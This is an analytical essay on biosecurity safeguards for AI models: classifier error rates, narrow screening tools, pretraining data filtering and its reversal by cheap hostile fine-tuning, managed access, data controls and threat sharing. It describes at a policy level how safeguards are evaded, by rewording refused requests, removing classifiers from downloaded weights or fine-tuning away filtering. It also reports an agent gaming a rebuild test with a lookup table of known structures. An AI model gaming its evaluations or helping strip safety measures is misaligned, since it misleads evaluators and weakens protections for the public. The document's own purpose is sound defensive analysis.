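Suppose a developer receives a million biology requests, of which ten are harmful. If a classifier catches a fraction *c* of harmful requests and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of legitimate ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

10c / (10c + 999,990f).

The first three rows of this table use LatchBio's rates, and the last is an invented classifier far better than any of the six.

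| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocked for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6 | 550,000 | 72,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2.4 | 275,000 | 115,000 |
| Nemotron | 0.9 | 120,000 | 133,000 |
| Invented: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |

If an investigator needed five minutes for each flag, reviewing Llama Guard 4's flags would occupy about 23 full-time employees for a year. Reviewing the hypothetical classifier's flags would take about 84 hours, but more than 99% of them would be wrong. For half of Llama Guard 4's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about eight legitimate requests in the million. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and developers should never treat it as proof that a user is dangerous.

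Real traffic would probably produce far fewer false positives. LatchBio's routine tasks are laboratory research on subjects like Ebola, while most people who ask a chatbot about biology want help with homework or a blood test. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's classifiers refused only 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that figure covers every subject. If 5% of the queries had been about biology, and all the mistaken refusals had been among them, the rate for biology would have been 1%, or 10,000 per million.

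Classifiers could catch real attackers' requests more or less often than they catch LatchBio's disguised tasks. Some would-be attackers will ask openly, which makes them easier to catch. Others will reword a refused request until it gets through. Someone planning an attack would also send many requests. If a classifier had an independent 24% chance of catching each one, it would have a 94% chance of flagging at least one of ten requests. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a classifier that misses one disguised request will tend to miss similar ones.

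Nobody knows how many requests are harmful, and investigators can't always tell afterwards whether a particular request was. Anthropic blocked several users this year whose work looked close to bioweapons research, but it doesn't know whether they meant to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

### Classifiers with narrower jobs

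A classifier does much better when it has to recognise only one kind of request. Quan, Hao and colleagues (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 2026) built BioSafe-Guard to spot requests to design toxic proteins. They started with a small language model already trained on biomedical papers and needed only 600 further examples, half of them harmful. BioSafe-Guard caught 98.9% of 631 new toxin requests and blocked 1% of 300 harmless protein requests. Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's classifier, caught about 84% of the toxin requests and blocked 11.3% of the harmless ones.

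A test can miss a classifier's false positives. Quan and colleagues built a classifier almost identical to BioSafe-Guard by training a general-purpose language model on the same 600 examples. It blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests, even fewer than BioSafe-Guard did. But when they used it to screen the questions in a standard biology exam before they reached a Gemini model, it blocked so many ordinary questions that the score fell from 94% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score was 93.2%.

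BioSafe-Guard's catch rate fell to 92% when people presented harmful requests as legitimate research. It processes only the first 512 tokens, and all its training prompts came from one template, so it may misclassify prompts in other languages or phrasings. Its developers review every application for access by hand. The licence on quanshu01's model page, *BioSafe-Guard*, forbids commercial use, so a start-up would need separate permission to put the model in a paid product.

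The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, is developing a screen for software that designs "binders", proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. The screen checks the target that the user enters. A protein language model turns the target into a set of numbers that reflects its function, and the screen compares these with the numbers for targets that could be dangerous to disrupt. Yassif, Teran and Palmer explain in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that comparing the designed protein with known toxins could miss a threat, because a new protein may look like nothing in nature.

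This shortcut is appealing because a list of known targets is much easier to compile than a list of every harmful design. So far NTI has shared only a very early version, and both the method and the database need work. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) gives a reason for caution about all such tools: whether a protein is harmful depends partly on its shape and its surroundings in the cell, most of which nobody can yet infer from the sequence alone.

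SecureMaxx addresses a weakness that LatchBio exposed in language models, which read raw sequences badly. A team built it in under 48 hours at a London hackathon. It gives an AI agent a tool that compares any DNA or protein sequence with databases of dangerous ones, and the agent decides when to use it. In one trial with ten hazardous and ten harmless DNA sequences, the agent refused none without the tool, but with it refused seven of the hazardous ones and none of the harmless ones. Each check took less than two seconds.

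If the agent decides when to run the check, it may skip some sequences. When the team asked it to document a folder of code, it checked the DNA files if there were one or three of them, but not if there were ten or fifty. A developer could fix this by having ordinary software check every sequence, regardless of what the agent decides. Twenty sequences are too few to show how often the tool would be wrong in daily use.

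### The nuclear classifier as a model for government help

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

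Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented conversations, which kept government secrets and customers' messages private. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The test found no false positives, but it included too few harmless prompts to show that the true rate is near zero. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic's overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about a quarter of them, perhaps 80, were harmless. If a test finds no errors among *n* items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is nearly 4%. On real traffic, the classifier did flag harmless conversations, some of them about news from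 the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared those.

The division of labour would suit biology well, because a government laboratory knows which questions matter and can check the answers, while a company knows how to build a classifier. A biology classifier would be harder to build, though, because much of the relevant knowledge is in ordinary journals and there are far more legitimate users. Anthropic shared its approach with "other leading AI companies" through the Frontier Model Forum, but a ten-person firm would need the finished classifier, since the NNSA is unlikely to spend a year red-teaming that firm's model.

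### What a useful public classifier would need

Building a classifier first requires labels from people who know the biology. Suppose three specialists each labeled the same 5,000 borderline requests, spending two minutes on each one. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the 500 hours of work would cost $75,000, less than many firms would pay one engineer for a year. The labels should have several levels, as in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, so that a public chatbot can be stricter than a service for verified scientists.

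The provider also needs test data, which it should keep private like any other biological test set. Wintermute and colleagues have released only two of their 107 tasks. The data should include many harmless items, ranging from school biology to advanced virology. By the 3/*n* rule, a provider would need to test about 3,000 legitimate requests without wrongly flagging any to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It should publish that rate alongside the catch rate, with separate figures for specialist research.

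A provider will have to update the classifier as attackers learn to avoid it and researchers take up new methods. Government testers could look for weaknesses before each release. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the UK AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, have already red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

Small firms would benefit from a hosted version as well as a download. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company offers no hosted service for Shieldstral, so a firm has to run it on its own hardware, though a single 16-gigabyte graphics chip is enough. With a hosted service, the provider can correct a mistake for every customer at once, and attackers can't practise on a private copy. But many drug companies would refuse to send their questions to an outside body. The provider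 could check those companies' identities and then give them a copy licensed for commercial use.

Finally, researchers need a way to appeal when the classifier blocks their requests. The developer should decide each appeal because it knows the customer, and ask the provider's biologists for help with difficult cases. If the classifier wrongly blocked 10,000 requests in a million and users appealed 1% of those blocks, there would be 100 appeals, which a small team could handle. Each successful appeal would also give the provider a labelled example of a request the classifier got wrong. The block notice shouldn't reveal which detail triggered the block, since that would help someone trying to evade the classifier.

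Some critics would fund other safeguards instead. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filtering content is fundamentally unsuited to biology and proposes identity checks like those banks use against money laundering. This proposal makes sense for specialist tools, whose users mostly belong to institutions that can vouch for them. But the developer of a general chatbot can't check the credentials of everyone who asks about a virus, so it still needs a classifier to identify which requests call for a check.

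### Why a classifier doesn't protect downloaded weights

A classifier is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. Unlike removing a model's refusals, this takes no further training. Even if the laboratory packaged the model and classifier together, a user could delete the code that calls the classifier.

A developer that releases its model's weights can still use a classifier on its own website, and so can cloud companies that host the model for customers. Those customers may be the majority of the model's users. But the people most determined to misuse the model have the strongest reason to run their own copy. A good biology classifier can help against them only before training, by identifying hazardous documents so they can be removed from the training data.

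## Supplying filtered training data and tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can strip out its classifier and refusals, so its developer needs safeguards that are built into the weights and hard to remove. The main one is data filtering, which keeps hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

The developer scores each document or protein sequence for hazard, removes everything above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. To measure the effect, it also needs to train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. The filtered model should do much worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous topics and about as well on everything else. Few small laboratories can afford to train a model twice, which is one reason to run these experiments jointly.

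### Filtering text for a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, is the fullest public test of data filtering on language models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web data and some on filtered versions of it.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for suspicious terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents passed this search and went straight into training. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then be used to filter the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main dataset.

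The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the team removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

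O'Brien and colleagues then tested their own models with hostile fine-tuning. Filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of the hazardous biology after harmless further training on Wikipedia text, whereas circuit breaking, a leading method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful topics, quickly stopped working. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own business data therefore has good reason to choose a filtered one, since it is less likely to undo the safeguard by accident.

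Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This is a serious gap for a model with web search, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document could also read it without the model.

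### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Filtering cut a medium-sized model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the team measured the drop against the model's lead over guessing:

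(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The reduction from filtering can be correctly reported as "a third" or "three points", but "a third" sounds much better. The unfiltered model was so close to guessing that it had little knowledge to remove. Scores on harmless subjects didn't fall significantly. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Chen and colleagues compared six filtering methods on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. A large model with written instructions did best, slightly ahead of a small classifier trained on labelled examples. But when they used the large model to double-check the small one's flags in real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. To certify a filter, a public provider therefore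 has to train models on the filtered data and test them, rather than rely on results from sample documents.

### Filtering viral proteins

Developers of biological AI models have also mostly relied on filtering training data. The training data for Evo 2, the large genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Until this autumn, nobody had measured how the durability of such filtering changes with a biological model's size.

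*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests data filtering on ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models that learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The team, from UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, trained models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filter was easier to write than one for text because protein databases already record each sequence's source organism.

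Filtering had more effect on larger models. One test measured how well each model predicts the laboratory-measured effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, in the filtered models. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Researchers who don't work on viruses would therefore lose very little if a university released the filtered model instead of the unfiltered one.

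Results varied widely around the average, though. Most of the loss in the largest model was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered model predicted best. Predictions for some other families hardly changed. A developer that published only the average could easily overstate the protection.

For the 650-million-parameter model, filtering out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the dataset. Filtering out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but the loss on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. The narrow filter might better suit a university whose researchers study viruses that infect bacteria.

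The team then fine-tuned the filtered models and recovered nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and $47 to $79 in the most expensive case, with 3 billion parameters. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would be around $1,000 for a model with 40 billion parameters, but nobody has tested that. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering effectively suppresses a chosen capability but is not a robust safeguard by itself. They released neither the models nor the fine-tuning code.

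### Why one result looks strong and the other weak

Filtering is far better than earlier methods, but it is still cheap to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* is often cited as good news about filtering, while the protein study seems like bad news. Much of the contrast arises because O'Brien and colleagues measured tampering in training steps and Maiwald and colleagues measured it in dollars. The results are close when both are expressed in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, and about $50 for a single run. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to carry out a hundred steps could almost certainly carry out thousands.

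A more important difference is the data an attacker would need. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted. Hazardous text is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Because that figure includes the tests, it isn't an estimate of an attacker's costs, but it suggests that computing would cost less than the data. The $80 for proteins leaves out the cost of collecting data, which is reasonable for sequences but might not be for other kinds of data.

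The need for expertise is a weaker barrier to removing safeguards than it was. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, and warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards.

Both studies also measured danger indirectly, through multiple-choice scores or mutation predictions. These results don't establish whether a model, filtered or not, could help someone cause an outbreak.

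### Other ways to make weights hard to alter

Most other methods change a model after its main training. They include unlearning and forms of adversarial training that train the model to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues report that the best of these lasted for dozens or hundreds of examples of hostile fine-tuning. They left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate and tended to damage the model's other abilities.

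In a newer approach, the developer steers hazardous knowledge into a small part of the network during training and deletes that part before publishing the weights. One training run then produces a reduced model for the public and a complete one for vetted users, which would suit a university with virologists to serve. Roland and colleagues (2026) have tried this on language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead refine filtering by removing individual words and passages, whereas earlier filters discarded whole documents. In their tests, as in the protein study, filtering had more effect on larger models.

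No method has solved the problem, and the methods have been hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each research group chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. It offers a free toolkit and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduces BioRiskEval, a similar test for genome models. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, says the results show that harmful knowledge can persist in a model trained on filtered data. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, makes a related point. A developer that has filtered its data therefore still has to test the finished weights.

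### What a provider could supply once for everyone

The filter itself is the easiest thing to share. O'Brien and colleagues calculated that their classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training did. The true share was probably higher, because the full filtering run occupied 80 H100s, a common type of AI chip, for a day and a half. At $4 per chip-hour, the price in the protein study, that run would cost about $11,500. By a standard rule of thumb, training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost about $75,000 at the same price, so filtering added something like 15%. Under either estimate, a laboratory with the money for training could also afford to run a filter.

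A small laboratory probably can't afford to test whether the filter works. Comparing three filtering thresholds with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data requires training four models, which would cost about $300,000 on the same assumptions. A provider could do this once and publish the filter with a recommended threshold and the measured losses. Each laboratory would then run the filter on its own data. The provider would need to repeat the experiment periodically with larger models and new hazards.

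A cleaned dataset would save more work, mainly for universities and small laboratories that train on public web data. But if the original dataset is also public, anyone can compare the two and see what the provider considered dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the material they had removed. The protection also depends on the developer adding no unfiltered data, because a single unchecked collection of scientific papers could restore the missing knowledge.

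A filtered base model would save start-ups the most, because they could fine-tune it without doing any large-scale training, but it would also be the hardest to keep attractive to them. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they say their models can't compete with others of the same size. A competitive model would need training on the scale of Reflection's Beam, so a public provider would get more for its money by paying to filter the training data for an established open-weight laboratory's next model and to test the filtering.

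The provider could also run a standard robustness test. At these model sizes, the computing costs less than $100 per attack, but a small laboratory would also need harmful training data for the attacks, which is expensive to make and unwise to circulate. The provider could hold the data itself, attack each new model in a secure setting and report the lowest cost of restoring the lost capability. It should date the result, because computing gets cheaper, and state that the figure is for the cheapest attack its testers found, since others may find a cheaper one.

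### Who would choose a filtered model

Most developers will choose the stronger of two free models, so a filtered model has to be about as good at everything its users care about. That seems achievable for many firms. A company that builds software for lawyers or accountants has no use for advanced virology, and it gains a safeguard that its own fine-tuning is unlikely to damage. A firm whose customers or insurers ask for evidence of biological safety could point to the filtering. Academic researchers may want filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model for experiments.

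A vaccine company would probably refuse a filtered model, at least as a download. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use whatever documents they are given, and this weakness could be an advantage in a hosted product. They suggest that a developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. A start-up could then serve vaccine researchers and the general public with one model, and would need to guard only the database.

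Filtering, like refusals, adds little protection if an attacker can download an unfiltered model of similar strength. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Filtering the strongest open-weight model might substantially reduce the total risk, but only until someone releases an unfiltered model that matches it. The number of developers using a provider's filter is therefore a poor measure of its success, because it could be high even if the models that pose the most risk were unfiltered.

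### Lending access to a model instead of publishing it

The developer of a risky biological model can also keep the weights private and offer the model through a hosted service. The host can then check who the users are, watch for odd patterns of requests and keep a classifier in place. Carter and Butchello (2026) describe how this could work in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, the nonprofit developing the screen for protein-design software. They sort tools into four levels of risk and relax the checks by one level for hosted use.

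| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
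| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason to use it |

At level 2, the host need only check the applicant's email address and institution. At level 3, it might also telephone the applicant and look up their publications. At level 4, it would ask for documents such as a grant award, or contact a colleague who knows the project.

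Hosting can also widen access. A biologist with no programming skills can't do much with a file of weights, but can use a website. Carter and Butchello see hosting as an important way to give researchers in poorer countries fair access. They also warn that checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, so several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria.

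Cost is the problem for a small team. The smaller organisations in the report's case studies mentioned cloud computing and legal fees, and somebody has to check each applicant for as long as the service runs. Renting one H100 round the clock at $4 an hour, for example, costs about $35,000 a year. A professor whose model gets twenty requests a day would pay that for a machine that is almost always idle.

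Carter and Butchello therefore recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and pay for new hosting platforms where none exist. Academic teams could use this form of public provision. A shared platform could host a hundred little-used models on a few machines, check each user once for all of them, and provide standard licences. It would also keep running after the doctoral students who built the models had left.

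Money might not be enough to persuade academics. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on promotion and tenure committees at an American university, argues that the framework overlooks academics' incentives. It took years to get these committees to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't count a managed release as comparable. The paper also raises concerns about the long-term cost of hosting, which free hosting would cover only for as long as the funder kept paying. To address the career problem, funders and journals could state in their rules that a hosted model with full access for reviewers satisfies their openness requirements.

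Users also have to trust the host. Some of NTI's interviewees thought researchers abroad might be unable or unwilling to use a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not identify themselves, for fear that their research subject would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. A university consortium or an international research funder might therefore attract more users than a national laboratory, even if the laboratory had better computers.

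### Controlling the data

A third possibility is to restrict the data that a dangerous model would need, as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed in *Science* in February. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels.

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers ordinary sequences and structures from viruses that infect complex organisms. The higher levels cover data on how viruses behave, with level 4 covering data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Users would need managed access at level 1, accredited identities at level 2, approval for their particular use at level 3, and further screening at level 4.

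For the top two levels, researchers would work inside "trusted research environments". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers study health records this way. Training large AI models would need much more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories can use, with fees to cover its running costs. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them, and the restrictions would not apply to a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

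This could eventually make life easier for small developers. If attackers can't get the data to restore a missing capability, a filtered model is safer to publish, and its developer needs fewer other safeguards. The protein study offers some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain groups of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those groups and no others, which suggests that the models really did need the missing data. (Maiwald and a senior author of that study, Oliver Crook, also worked on the data-levels paper.)

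But the proposed rules would cover only new data, and the sequences that restored the ESM-2 models are already public, so the data levels can't protect today's filtered protein models. They could protect future laboratory results on how viruses spread or evade immunity, which are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities depend on this kind of data, but they acknowledge that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if sequences turned out to be enough.

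### Whether coding agents can rebuild a withheld tool

Withholding a model is less useful if other people can easily rebuild it. In October, UK AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the tool's training data, either the abstract or the full text of the paper about it, one graphics chip and 12 hours without the internet. The researchers then scored one function of each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score.

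The simplest tool was a closed-source program that designs drug-like molecules. All four agents' copies matched it, averaging between 99% and 102% of its score. The score only measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, so it doesn't show that the copies were as useful as the original. The next tool, ProteinMPNN, proposes protein sequences that fit a given shape. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score, and the weakest agent averaged 77%.

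No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it cheated by returning known structures from a lookup table. The failures don't prove that the tool is safe from copying, because the original developers' code also produced nothing usable in 12 hours on the same chip.

An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, including the agent's fees. Publishing less about the method gave little protection. For ProteinMPNN, agents that saw only the abstract averaged 84.5%, compared with 92.2% for those that had the full paper. The agents may have relied partly on memory, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years and the researchers found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the closed-source program. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer agent, also did well on SecureBio's similar task.

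Managed access is most important for tools whose training data the researchers supplied themselves. If a tool's data are public and it is cheap to train, a determined person can get around a platform that checks users by training their own copy, perhaps in a day and for the price of a meal. If the data come from unpublished experiments, an outsider has to repeat the experiments first, which takes a laboratory and far more money. A funder with a limited hosting budget should therefore start with tools trained on unpublished data, and host the data under the same controls as the model.

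## Sharing threat information beyond the largest companies

Tests, filters and classifiers go out of date as people find new ways around them, and the companies with the most users usually learn of these first. Six of the largest companies agreed in March 2025 to warn each other. Smaller developers have no comparable arrangement for biological misuse.

### Why a newcomer has the most to learn

Some useful warnings describe a weakness in a safeguard, such as a style of jailbreak that gets past several companies' classifiers. Others describe attempted misuse, such as a cluster of new accounts that each ask for part of the same thing. A third kind describes a concerning new capability, such as a model's ability to run a protein-design tool without expert help.

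A small developer can't collect much of this from its own traffic. Suppose again that ten in every million biology requests are harmful. A company that receives 100 million biology requests a month gets about 1,000 harmful ones, while a start-up that receives 20,000 gets one every five months. If one harmful request in a hundred uses a particular new jailbreak, the large company will see it about ten times a month and the start-up about once every 40 years. An attacker who has practised on the large company's model could succeed against the start-up's on the first try.

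Warnings about capabilities also help developers whose models are well behind the best. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that weaker models may later gain abilities that only the most advanced have today. A small laboratory can therefore use a finding about this year's best model to decide what to test for in its own model next year.

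For an open-weight laboratory, the most useful reports may come from companies that host its model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also publishes lists of tests and safeguards. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

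- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).
- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it.
- Capabilities of concern, including those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The second category covers only threats to the models themselves, so it may not include a user who asks for help with a pathogen without trying to trick the model.

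Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluations, safeguards and incident response. This restriction should stop a company from using a rival's warning to build a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results of its information-sharing agreement. Its early briefings drew on work that members had already published, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and jailbreaks found by Anthropic. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" biology prompts, which could serve either research or harm.

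In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) said sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gave no examples or numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of how the agreement was implemented and used as unclear, and the later documents only partly clarify them.

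### Who can join, and what the others miss

To join the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, a company had to show that it could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership*. It also had to publish guidelines for managing the models' risks, have a review process that could delay a release, and support outside safety research. Members had to commit to at least three years of financial support, a long commitment for a start-up with eighteen months of cash.

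The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model already in wide use for at least 12 months. So a well-funded open-weight laboratory less than a year behind the leaders might pass the capability test. A start-up with a modest chatbot would not, and neither would a university team with a protein model, because that model isn't general-purpose.

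The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so the first stage would leave out most small developers. In May it was still working on that expansion.

Non-members still get whatever the companies and the Frontier Model Forum publish, such as OpenAI's misuse reports and the Forum's lists of biological tests. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* explains that experts review this material before publication because it could spread hazardous information or draw attention to it. This review is sensible, but it means the public version comes out later and contains less.

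The collections of jailbreaks are probably the biggest loss, because a start-up could run many of them against its own model in an afternoon. A developer with money can partly replace them, as Reflection did when it bought jailbreaks from vendors. The private test data for biology prompts would be harder to replace. The Forum says it wants to share with the wider field some material that is too sensitive to publish, but it hasn't said which developers would qualify.

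### The US government's planned centre

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and water companies already have such centres for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security would set up the new one with the Commerce Department's testing centre (then called CAISI) and the White House's cyber director. Its stated purpose was to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

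In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, described the centre as a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date. He also wanted to avoid copying what private groups already do, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a launch since.

The federal government has moved faster on software security. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (Mayer Brown, 2026). Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, but officials did not name them, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*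 (Claims Journal, 2026).

CISA's role has become less clear. Geller reported in November that public discussion of the White House's new AI task force had left out the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

None of these plans mentions biological misuse. The executive order's clearinghouse covers software flaws, and a jailbreak that produces advice about viruses may not count as a software flaw. Small AI developers might eventually be able to join the AI-ISAC, but its stated aim is to protect infrastructure operators.

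Two other proposals would each fill part of the gap. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) notes that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological threats. Hersman, a GovAI researcher who once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a classified "AI Threat Fusion Center" that would start with biology and serve frontier companies first, though Hersman wants a way to add others. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) agrees that developers need biological threat information from the government to build good safeguards.

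The second proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is open to a much wider range of organisations but concerns AI security in general. More than 120 technology organisations in an Nvidia-led alliance proposed it in August. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and might publish reusable tests and detection rules. No single company could control its findings. A biology scheme could copy most of this design.

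Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, favours building on existing channels over creating new ones. He told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that this would be faster because the participants already trust each other. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes a similar case for the existing cybersecurity centres. But the Forum's channel leaves out smaller developers, and the cybersecurity centres don't specialise in biology. A public provider could solve both problems by receiving warnings from the Forum and passing suitable versions to smaller developers. The Forum's members would then have to trust one more organisation instead of several hundred.

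### How a wider scheme could work

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues suggest a clearinghouse in which "finders" report a dangerous capability to a coordinator, who alerts the people able to respond. In one of their worked examples, an update makes an open-source biological design tool much more useful for designing pathogens, and the coordinator's warning lets governments follow the technology and prepare countermeasures. The finder in that case could easily be a university team, so small developers would have information to give as well as receive.

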